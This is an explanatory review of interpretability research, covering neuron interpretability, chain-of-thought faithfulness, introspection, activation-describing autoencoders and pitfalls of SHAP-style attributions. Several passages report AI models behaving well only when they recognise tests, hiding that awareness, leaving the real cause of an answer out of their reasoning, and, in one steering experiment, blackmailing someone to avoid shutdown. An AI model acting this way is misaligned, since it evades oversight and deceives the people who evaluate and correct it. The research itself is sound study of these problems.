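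In the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. He helped find some of the original examples and now works at the AI company Goodfire. He says the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. He also retrained the image classifier with an improved design but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

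Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction as a pole. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. Apparent mixtures of jobs often result from gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the percentages a rough pointer, because the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single job.

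*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more directly on another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a small number of strong activations. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. If a neuron responds only to tennis, a description as vague as "sport" could pass, because little random text is about sport.

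Their other result is more impressive. They ablated a neuron, used its description to guess how active it would have been at each word, and replaced its activations with those guesses. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo. The descriptions therefore capture much of what neurons contribute to the model, as well as the sort of text they respond to.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) provided further support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model added "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Its inputs suggest two unrelated functions, but its output is the same in both cases. They also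 found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The model may have backups, or each neuron may supply a small share. In either case, ablating one neuron at a time would reveal little.

Reactions to Cammarata's essay were mixed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton could be right even if Cammarata's 90% is accurate, because describing each neuron is only a start on explaining how billions of interactions produce an answer. Every neuron in the "exclusive or" network above has a one-line formula, yet two accounts of the algorithm fit the network.

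### Is there one true mechanism to find?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as a kind of scientific realism, because the field aims to discover the one true algorithm behind a behaviour. In one sense such an algorithm certainly exists, since the network performs one exact computation and its parameters specify every step. The dispute is over whether a much shorter description can also be uniquely correct.

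Realists have a reasonable answer to some of the rival circuits. "A is enough" and "B is enough" are both true of max(A, B), and they conflict only if each is treated as the complete explanation. The right account includes both parts and the fact that each can replace the other. This answer doesn't work for the two readings of h₁, which assign different meanings to the same neuron. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who want a single explanation could adopt stricter criteria. Others could ask only that an explanation help people predict or control what the network does.

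In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and taken up a more practical aim. The team now chooses a task with a measurable result that bears on AI safety and tries the simplest methods first. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly making them reconstruct network activity more accurately, and felt that this had taught it little about whether the latents were useful. The team still considers autoencoders a good way to discover things nobody thought to look for.

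Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without a full account of how the model recognises tests, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

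Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know what happened inside the models during the attacks.

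Some of the strongest results of 2026 are of this practical kind. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to rebuild the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with the tool than without it. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers used other methods to confirm their audit findings.

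In another case, Anthropic's researchers were looking for the cause of a worrying behaviour in Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested several latents related to desperation in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally refused, but strengthening one of the latents made it commit the blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. The latent that led to blackmail was also the only one whose later connections suggested acting on desperation rather than merely discussing it, so the connections had correctly predicted which latent mattered.

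One reader of DeepMind's announcement objected that scientists can rarely predict the uses of the most important discoveries, so demanding results on short-term tasks could drive researchers away from such discoveries. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true and want some of the field to continue basic science. They also admit that a practical task can be a poor guide. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives people strategically.

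## Can a language model explain its own answers?

A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and the model will reply in ordinary sentences. Asking requires no access to the network's internals, unlike probing or circuit analysis. But the explanation is more output from the same model, and even a fluent explanation may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

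A chain of thought is reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. The model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so the chain of thought can affect the answer. If a model works out 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it can use both numbers when it writes 408. An explanation written after the answer cannot have affected the answer. It can still be true, but only if the model can recover what led to the answer.

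A model's chain of thought doesn't always affect its answer, because the model may already favour an answer and write steps that lead to it. Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and rewording them. If a serious mistake in a step leaves the answer unchanged, the answer probably did not depend on that step. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main finding that the influence of the written reasoning varied substantially between tasks.

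### Why training makes explanations plausible

Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, so they learn to continue "I chose B because" with the kind of reason a person would give. People can be wrong about their own reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments from 1977 in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the training text also contains examples of introspection, so models can learn to act as if they were introspecting whether or not they are.

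Developers then usually train the model to produce answers that human raters approve of, but the raters see only the text, not the computation behind it. Suppose a user suggests B and the model answers B because of that suggestion. It could explain the answer by mentioning the suggestion or by giving a neat argument for B. Many raters would prefer the argument, so training would favour the unfaithful explanation. If developers instead reward only correct final answers, the reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning mentions. Both kinds of training can therefore produce explanations that are convincing but false, though neither guarantees it.

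### The hint experiments

Researchers can test a model's explanation by deliberately influencing its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions that influence. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023. In one version, they showed models several solved multiple-choice questions in which the first option was always correct. The models then tended to choose the first option on new questions, but their explanations generally gave other reasons for the choice and did not mention the option's position.

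Chen and colleagues (2025) put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and measured how often models mentioned a hint that had influenced their answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. In another test, reinforcement learning made models use hints more often to earn rewards, but they mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

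Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions with four options each. The procedure had four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

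This left 10,276 cases with written hints. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not consistently higher for larger models.

Young also scored the cases with a second procedure, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The results depended heavily on the scoring:

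| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

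The phrase search counted any chain of thought that mentioned the professor's opinion. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on that opinion, so it could reject a chain that mentioned the professor and then argued for the option on other grounds. The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests this is because his hints were more explicit, his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and the model may have been updated between the two studies.

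Users who see only the final answer would learn much less. A rough keyword count found signs that the model acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as models systematically suppressing the acknowledgement. But the prompt asked them to select one option without asking for an explanation, so many answers may have omitted the hint because they omitted most of the reasoning.

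### What the hint experiments can miss

Some answers may change to the hinted option by chance. Each type of hint had 5,976 runs, and with the hint about an earlier conversation, the answer changed to the hinted option in 650 of them. If 2% of the runs would have switched to that option anyway, chance would account for about 120 of the 650 cases. In those cases, a chain of thought that left out the hint would count as unfaithful even though the hint had no effect.

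A model can leave out a real influence on its answer without giving a false reason. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a professor's opinion in the prompt might lead a model to reconsider an option and find an argument that determines its answer. The written argument would be incomplete but would still describe part of what produced the answer. This defence does not apply if the model would have accepted any option the professor named and written an argument to match.

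How often a model acknowledges a hint can also depend on the hint's content. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single rate therefore cannot describe how faithful a model is in general.

The experiments also need models that follow the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models do this less often as they improve, which leaves fewer cases to score. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the company says it had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning was faithful.

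### Explanations that help predict other answers

Mayne and colleagues test whether a model's explanation helps people predict its answers in other cases. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease and cites the patient's age. A reader who trusts the explanation should think the answer more likely to change for a similar patient of a different age. If it often does, the reader has learned something from the explanation about how the model reaches its answers.

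The researchers gave 18 language models yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. For each question they found a similar case in the data, usually one that differed in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted the original model's answer to the similar case. They made one prediction after seeing only the original question and answer, and another after also seeing the explanation. The score is

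gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 9 ÷ 30, or 30% of the possible improvement. A score of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped on average, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11% to 37%. Chains of thought led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users. The gain varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. This limited the possible gain to 78% for one model and 91% for another, but both gained only about 35%.

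An explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 15% of cases for the smallest open models and about 7% for frontier models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Both choices spared the women, which the stated principle does not explain.

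In the income data, however, misleading explanations were not linked to sex, race or age. They were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation. Mayne and colleagues think most of the failures they found came from difficulty describing relevant factors, not from hiding social bias.

To find out whether models know something special about themselves, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer:

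| Model family | Gain, own explanation | Gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were better than another model's, and Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence of self-knowledge. But the advantage is small, since explanations from another model, which has no access to the first model's computation, provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit may therefore come from a sensible account of why any capable model would give that answer.

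These results are compatible with the hint experiments, because an explanation can correctly describe how a model weighs age and blood pressure but leave out a hint that changed the answer. The prediction test also measures how useful explanations are on average, when models have no clear reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues warn that the test may not give enough assurance where a single failure would be serious, and that it does not show what happens when a model has an incentive to hide its reasoning.

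### Can models report their internal states?

Lindsey tested self-reports by changing a model's internal activity and asking the model about the change. He obtained a pattern for "all caps" by recording the model's activity on text in capitals and subtracting its activity on a control prompt. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during a conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed one related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

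Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the researchers added the pattern at a suitable layer and strength. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and that they may have invented other details in their replies, such as how the thought "felt".

He requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes. The model must not infer the state from its own earlier output, and it must represent the fact that it is in that state before reporting it. His experiments provide only indirect evidence for this last condition. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed models' internal states while keeping the visible text the same. It found evidence that these changes affected the models' reports and that the models did some internal processing of the state before answering.

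In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) offer a simpler explanation. In Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual exactly when someone had injected a concept, so a model that only detected unusual states would give the same answers. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference between the two. The researchers couldn't run this test on the Claude models, whose internal activity is not available outside Anthropic.

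They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels calculated from their own internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input's word vectors did about as well. As with the probes on random networks, much of the information was already in the words, so the models could have succeeded without any special access to their internal activity.

Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment that comes closer to testing whether models can explain a decision. In it, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features in a decision, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have learned them from human text. But the models may have learned facts about themselves during training without observing each decision as they made it.

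Self-reports may also cover only part of what happens inside a model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) found that models can report on a limited set of their internal representations, while a much larger amount of processing is automatic. If a decision depended on that automatic processing, the model might be unable to describe it.

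### Translating internal activity into words

Researchers can also train a separate language model to describe the activity. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains one to answer questions about another model's activity. The training questions have known answers, such as which words came before or after the activity, or what a hidden instruction contained. Researchers can therefore check the answers during training, but a good score on these questions does not guarantee a correct answer to "Is this model trying to deceive the user?"

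The natural language autoencoders from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 don't need known answers, because their score depends only on how well a second model rebuilds the activity from the first model's description:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activity) ÷ (average squared error from always guessing the mean)

A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe a language model's internal activity in words and a second model to rebuild the activity from that description. For three Claude models, the reconstruction score was about 0.6 to 0.8. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activity. Suppose there are just two patterns of activity, one for questions about France and one for questions about Germany. The first model could describe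 them as "about to lie" and "about to tell the truth". The second could learn this code and rebuild both patterns perfectly, although neither description is true.

Training makes such codes less likely in two ways: both models first learn from summaries of the text that preceded the activity, and a penalty then keeps the descriptions close to that style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training and could reveal facts such as a user's occupation. But the descriptions also contain false claims about the input text, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of these errors does not fall with training. Readers can check these claims against the text, but it is harder to check claims about what the model believes or intends.

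The researchers therefore looked for other evidence. In one case, the description showed that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activity from both versions and added the difference to the model. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. In another case, descriptions suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data with translated prompts but untranslated responses.

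The evidence is weaker for descriptions of what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, as expected, the descriptions showed more signs of "being tested" the less realistic they made the prompts. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the model's activity merely tracked artificial wording.

### Less of the reasoning is written down

By late 2026, written reasoning had become a less complete record of how models solve problems. In December, Lindsey reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that better initial training and some changes to a model's design improve this ability. They expect more intelligent models to be harder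 to monitor through their chains of thought.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the institute also found that some models can complete fairly hard tasks without writing down how they solved them. Every sentence in a chain of thought could therefore be true even if it left out most of the network's computation, and a reader could not tell from the text how much was missing.

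## What does an explanation of a model say about the world?

Even a complete and accurate account of how a model makes its predictions may not explain why the outcomes it predicts happen. A model learns which features are associated with an outcome in its training data, and a feature can be associated with an outcome for many reasons other than causing it.

### Why asthma seemed to lower the risk of death

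In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large healthcare project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which assigned a lower risk to patients with a history of asthma. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this rule reflected a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

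The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death predicts well for patients who get the usual care, but it is dangerous as a guide to who needs that care. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 20% would die at home, and the average for all patients is 11%. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts 5% for asthmatic patients. If the hospital sends them home based on that prediction, their risk rises to 20%. An explanation that gives asthma a negative score would correctly describe the model, and more records of the same kind would confirm the pattern.

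The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, and the researchers assumed they had learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but decided against using the networks on patients because the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. For example, pregnant women might also have had a low death rate because of aggressive treatment.

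Two decades later, Caruana and his co-authors trained a readable additive model, with one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features, on the records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, and it also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Its predictions were also lower for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. A doctor can delete or redraw a misleading curve in such a model, but recognising one takes medical knowledge that the model does not contain.

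Whether the asthma curve needs repair depends on how people use the model. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

### Features that help without being related to the outcome

Asthma was at least statistically related to survival in the records. A feature can get a high score without any such relation. Suppose the outcome is s, and a model has two features:

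x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

Let s and the disturbance n be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Features available | Best prediction of s | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ only | x₁ / 2 | 0.5 |
| both | x₁ − x₂ | 0 |

On its own, x₂ is useless for predicting s. But it lets the model subtract the disturbance from x₁, so the best model gives x₂ a weight of −1. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses this example to show how the weights can mislead readers into thinking that the two features contribute equally, although x₂ carries only the disturbance. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable.

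*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes how a medical model could use a feature that is unrelated to the disease it predicts. A substance in the blood might indicate a disease, but its normal level might differ between men and women, even though the disease is equally common in both. A good model would use the patient's sex to correct for this difference. A doctor who saw that the model gives weight to sex might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

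The common explanation methods all give x₂ some importance. Shuffling x₂ raises the squared error from 0 to 2, while shuffling x₁ raises it to 4. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the marginal Shapley values are 3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂, and the conditional values are 1.25 and −0.25. In the conditional version, x₂ contributes nothing if it is added first. If it is added after x₁, it lowers the best guess from 1.5 to 1, because it shows that more of x₁ was disturbance than expected.

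*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general version of this problem. It finds that permutation importance, partial dependence plots, LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and both versions of SHAP generally give the suppressor some importance. A few methods give it none, including Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example above, that covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

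Wilming, Budding and colleagues had already tested such methods on 100 datasets of 1,000 artificial images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The two classes differed in the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right, so a classifier could use the upper right corner to remove the disturbance from the upper left. They measured how well each importance map separated class-related pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect separation. Even when the classifiers were almost always correct, LIME and permutation importance scored only about 0.6, while Pattern came close to 1. Permutation importance rated the upper right corner, which contained only the disturbance, above the lower left, which contained only the signal.

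This test counts every pixel unrelated to the class as a mistake, even if the classifier uses it. It therefore favours methods based on covariance, and a low score does not mean that a method is unfaithful to the classifier. Pattern also scores each feature separately, so it can miss features that affect the outcome only in combination. If the outcome is the product of two independent features with mean 0, as in the earlier Z × W example, Pattern gives both a score of zero.

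### Is the score wrong?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, blame these problems on the lack of a formal definition of a correct explanation. They point out that the paper introducing LIME never defined which features the method should highlight, so the algorithm itself became the definition of importance. They want researchers to state what a user needs to know as a mathematical problem before designing a method, and then to test the method on data where the right answer is known. Different questions would lead to different definitions of correctness. For many purposes, they propose that, at minimum, a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome.

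A defender of SHAP or LIME can reply that the score for x₂ describes the model correctly, because the output of x₁ − x₂ falls by 1 when x₂ rises by 1 and x₁ stays the same. An engineer who saw a score of zero for x₂ might remove that input and ruin the predictions. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that most uses of explanations need scores that are true to the model.

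The reply is correct but incomplete. Haufe and his co-authors accept that a developer may want a list of the features a model uses, but many users want to know what a feature is doing in the model, which they can't learn from a score alone. Suppose n is a difference between men and women that affects the measurement x₁ but not the outcome. The model x₁ − x₂ outputs s, which is unrelated to sex. A regulator who saw the large score for x₂ might ban the feature as discriminatory. The best remaining model would be x₁ / 2, and its predictions would depend on sex.

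A readable model has the same problem. If x₁ and x₂ were independent and the outcome equalled their difference, the best model would again be x₁ − x₂, but a high x₂ would go with a low outcome. A reader can't tell from the formula which of the two situations produced the data.

The same ambiguity affects the search for faults in image classifiers. A watermark may get a high attribution score because it appears mostly on pictures of one class, so the classifier uses it as a shortcut and fails on pictures without it. But the classifier may also use the watermark only to remove its effect on the rest of the picture. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that attribution scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases, and that a classifier of the second kind need not get worse on pictures without the watermark. In the example with s and n, the model's output still equals s when n is set to 0.

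### Advice about what to change

Recourse is advice about how to get a better decision. Such advice provably cannot always be stable, and following it may change a model's prediction without changing the outcome. Suppose people who are careful with money tend to have savings accounts, and a bank's model gives applicants a higher score for having one. Opening an account would improve an applicant's score but would not make her more careful with money. Similarly, a drug that lowers a fever can change the output of a model that diagnoses infections from temperature without curing the infection.

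Chen and colleagues tested marginal and conditional Shapley values as advice to loan applicants, using a model trained on LendingClub loans to predict default. For each applicant, they set up to ten features to their average values, starting with the feature that had the highest score. Following the marginal scores lowered the predicted risk much more than following the conditional scores, which can credit features that the model ignores. This is good evidence for using marginal scores if the applicant only wants the model to approve her. The experiment did not measure whether the changes would make any applicant more likely to repay.

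It also changed features one at a time, which people often cannot do. Suppose a model adds 2 points for each year in the current job and subtracts 0.5 for each year of age. An applicant who needs 3 more points might read that she should stay in her job for another 1.5 years. But she will also be 1.5 years older by then, so she will gain only 2.25 points and will have to wait two years in total.

Giving correct advice requires knowing how a change in one feature affects the others. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and others that defines recourse as the smallest set of actions that leads to the desired decision, given a causal model of the features. Karimi and his co-authors proved that one generally needs perfect knowledge of that causal model to guarantee that advice will work, and observational data alone cannot provide such knowledge. They then developed methods that need only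 partial knowledge.

### How medical papers describe their SHAP scores

SHAP's own documentation includes an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, which warns against using tools like SHAP to decide which features to manipulate. Some medical papers repeat this warning more clearly than others.

*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, states that a high SHAP score for embryo quality or the woman's age does not show that changing that factor would change the chance of a live birth. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of brain haemorrhage, says that SHAP does not infer causality, although it says so in a section headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis". *Compare the prognosis of pancreatic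 cancer patients with different treatment modalities* says that SHAP values clarify the features' "role in different outcomes", which a reader could easily take as a claim about the disease.

Three papers are too few to show how common each practice is. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies that applied AI to kidney disease. Only 16 reported any explanation method, and seven of those used SHAP. The review found that the explanations were mostly technical exercises without clinical validation, but it did not count how many studies treated a score as a cause.

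### What a causal conclusion needs

An analyst who wants to use a model to learn about the world first has to check that the model fits the world. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome from a known formula with curves and interactions, and fitted three models. The linear model's plots of the features' effects could only be straight lines, and the plots from a random forest that had overfitted its training data were noisy. The third model, which had low error on both training and new data, produced the plots closest to the true effects. A low error on new data therefore supports conclusions about associations but not about causes, as the error-free model x₁ − x₂ and the accurate pneumonia model illustrate.

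A causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, can supply some of the missing information. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose follows the formula

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the others, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. If the test shows a glucose level of 130, the probability of diabetes is 57% for a patient who ate 50 grams of carbohydrates but only 5% for one who ate 70 grams. The larger breakfast explains the high reading, so diabetes is less likely. Conditional Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative score, as if a big breakfast protected people from diabetes.

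Martin and Haufe change how the calculation treats the other features. They measure the importance of a feature X alongside a set of other features S as

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where Y is the outcome and do(S) means that somebody sets the features in S from outside instead of observing them. If a doctor set a patient's glucose to 130 with an infusion, the reading would no longer carry information about breakfast or diabetes. Knowing the size of the breakfast would then not change the probability of diabetes, so carbohydrates score zero. Glucose keeps its positive score.

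The new scores still do not measure causal effects. In this example, glucose has a positive score, but lowering a patient's glucose would not cure her diabetes, because the diabetes raises the glucose. Martin and Haufe compare their method with one that also sets X from outside, which gives both features a score of zero because neither causes diabetes. That method would suit someone looking for a treatment, while the new scores suit someone looking for signs of the disease. Both methods depend on the causal graph. An algorithm recovered the graph from simulated linear data with a suitable kind of noise, but experts usually have to supply it. The calculation also assumes that no hidden factor affects several of the variables.

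An experiment can test a causal claim without a full graph. For example, a bank could offer a budgeting course to a random half of its applicants and compare the repayment rates of the two halves. Running the model on altered inputs, by contrast, is an experiment only on the model. Real experiments are not always possible. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to alter or randomise patients' care just to get better data. For example, a hospital could not send home a random selection of asthmatic patients with pneumonia to measure their death rate.

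Explanations can help researchers choose what to test in experiments. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional Shapley values ranked more of those 40 genes near the top than marginal Shapley values did, because the model used only some of the genes in each correlated group. The simulated response was a simple sum of the 40 genes' activity plus noise, so the ranking might be less useful for choosing which genes to test with a real drug.

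### Putting the genes first

Asymmetric Shapley values use partial knowledge of the causal order. van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) apply them to colorectal cancer in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*. Their data cover 845 patients, and their model uses gene activity, disease stage, age, sex and tumour site to predict how long a patient will live without a relapse. They measure accuracy with the C-index, which is roughly the share of patient pairs that the model puts in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5.

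Removing the gene data lowered the model's score only from 0.754 to 0.731, but genes may still matter to the outcome. If they affect it partly by making the disease more advanced, the disease stage already reflects much of their influence.

Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes are added before their effects, so the genes must be added before the stage. Ordinary Shapley values average over every order. Suppose either feature alone would add 0.20 to the accuracy, and both together would add 0.25. Ordinary Shapley values give each feature 0.125. Asymmetric values give the genes 0.20 and the stage 0.05, because the stage is credited only with the accuracy it adds once the genes are included.

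For the cancer model, the two versions divided the 0.254 above guessing as follows:

| | Ordinary | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Disease stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, sex and tumour site | 0.033 | 0.019 |

The genes' share rises from about half to about two-thirds. Both columns describe the same model and the same 169 test patients, so the whole difference comes from the assumption that genes come first. The study did not test that assumption. It is plausible for inherited genes, but the study measured gene activity, which can also change as a tumour grows. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading the scores as causal effects without further assumptions, because researchers often don't know whether the genes and features such as age are linked directly or through an unmeasured common cause.

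## Do explanations help the people who use them?

An explanation can help people predict what a model will do, catch its mistakes, make better decisions with its advice, or trust it to the right degree. An explanation that helps with one of these may not help with the others.

Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions with a model's advice. Let p be the share of the advice that is correct, a the share of correct advice she accepts, and w the share of wrong advice she accepts. Then

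her accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

If p = 0.8, a = 0.80 and w = 0.40, she is right 76% of the time. If explanations make her more willing to accept any advice, a might rise to 0.85 and w to 0.60. Her accuracy would still be 76%, although she would accept 50% more wrong answers. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same change would raise her accuracy from 79% to about 83%. With one that is right half the time, her accuracy would fall from 70% to 62.5%. The result of an experiment therefore depends partly on the error rate the experimenters choose for the model.

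### Seeing the formula

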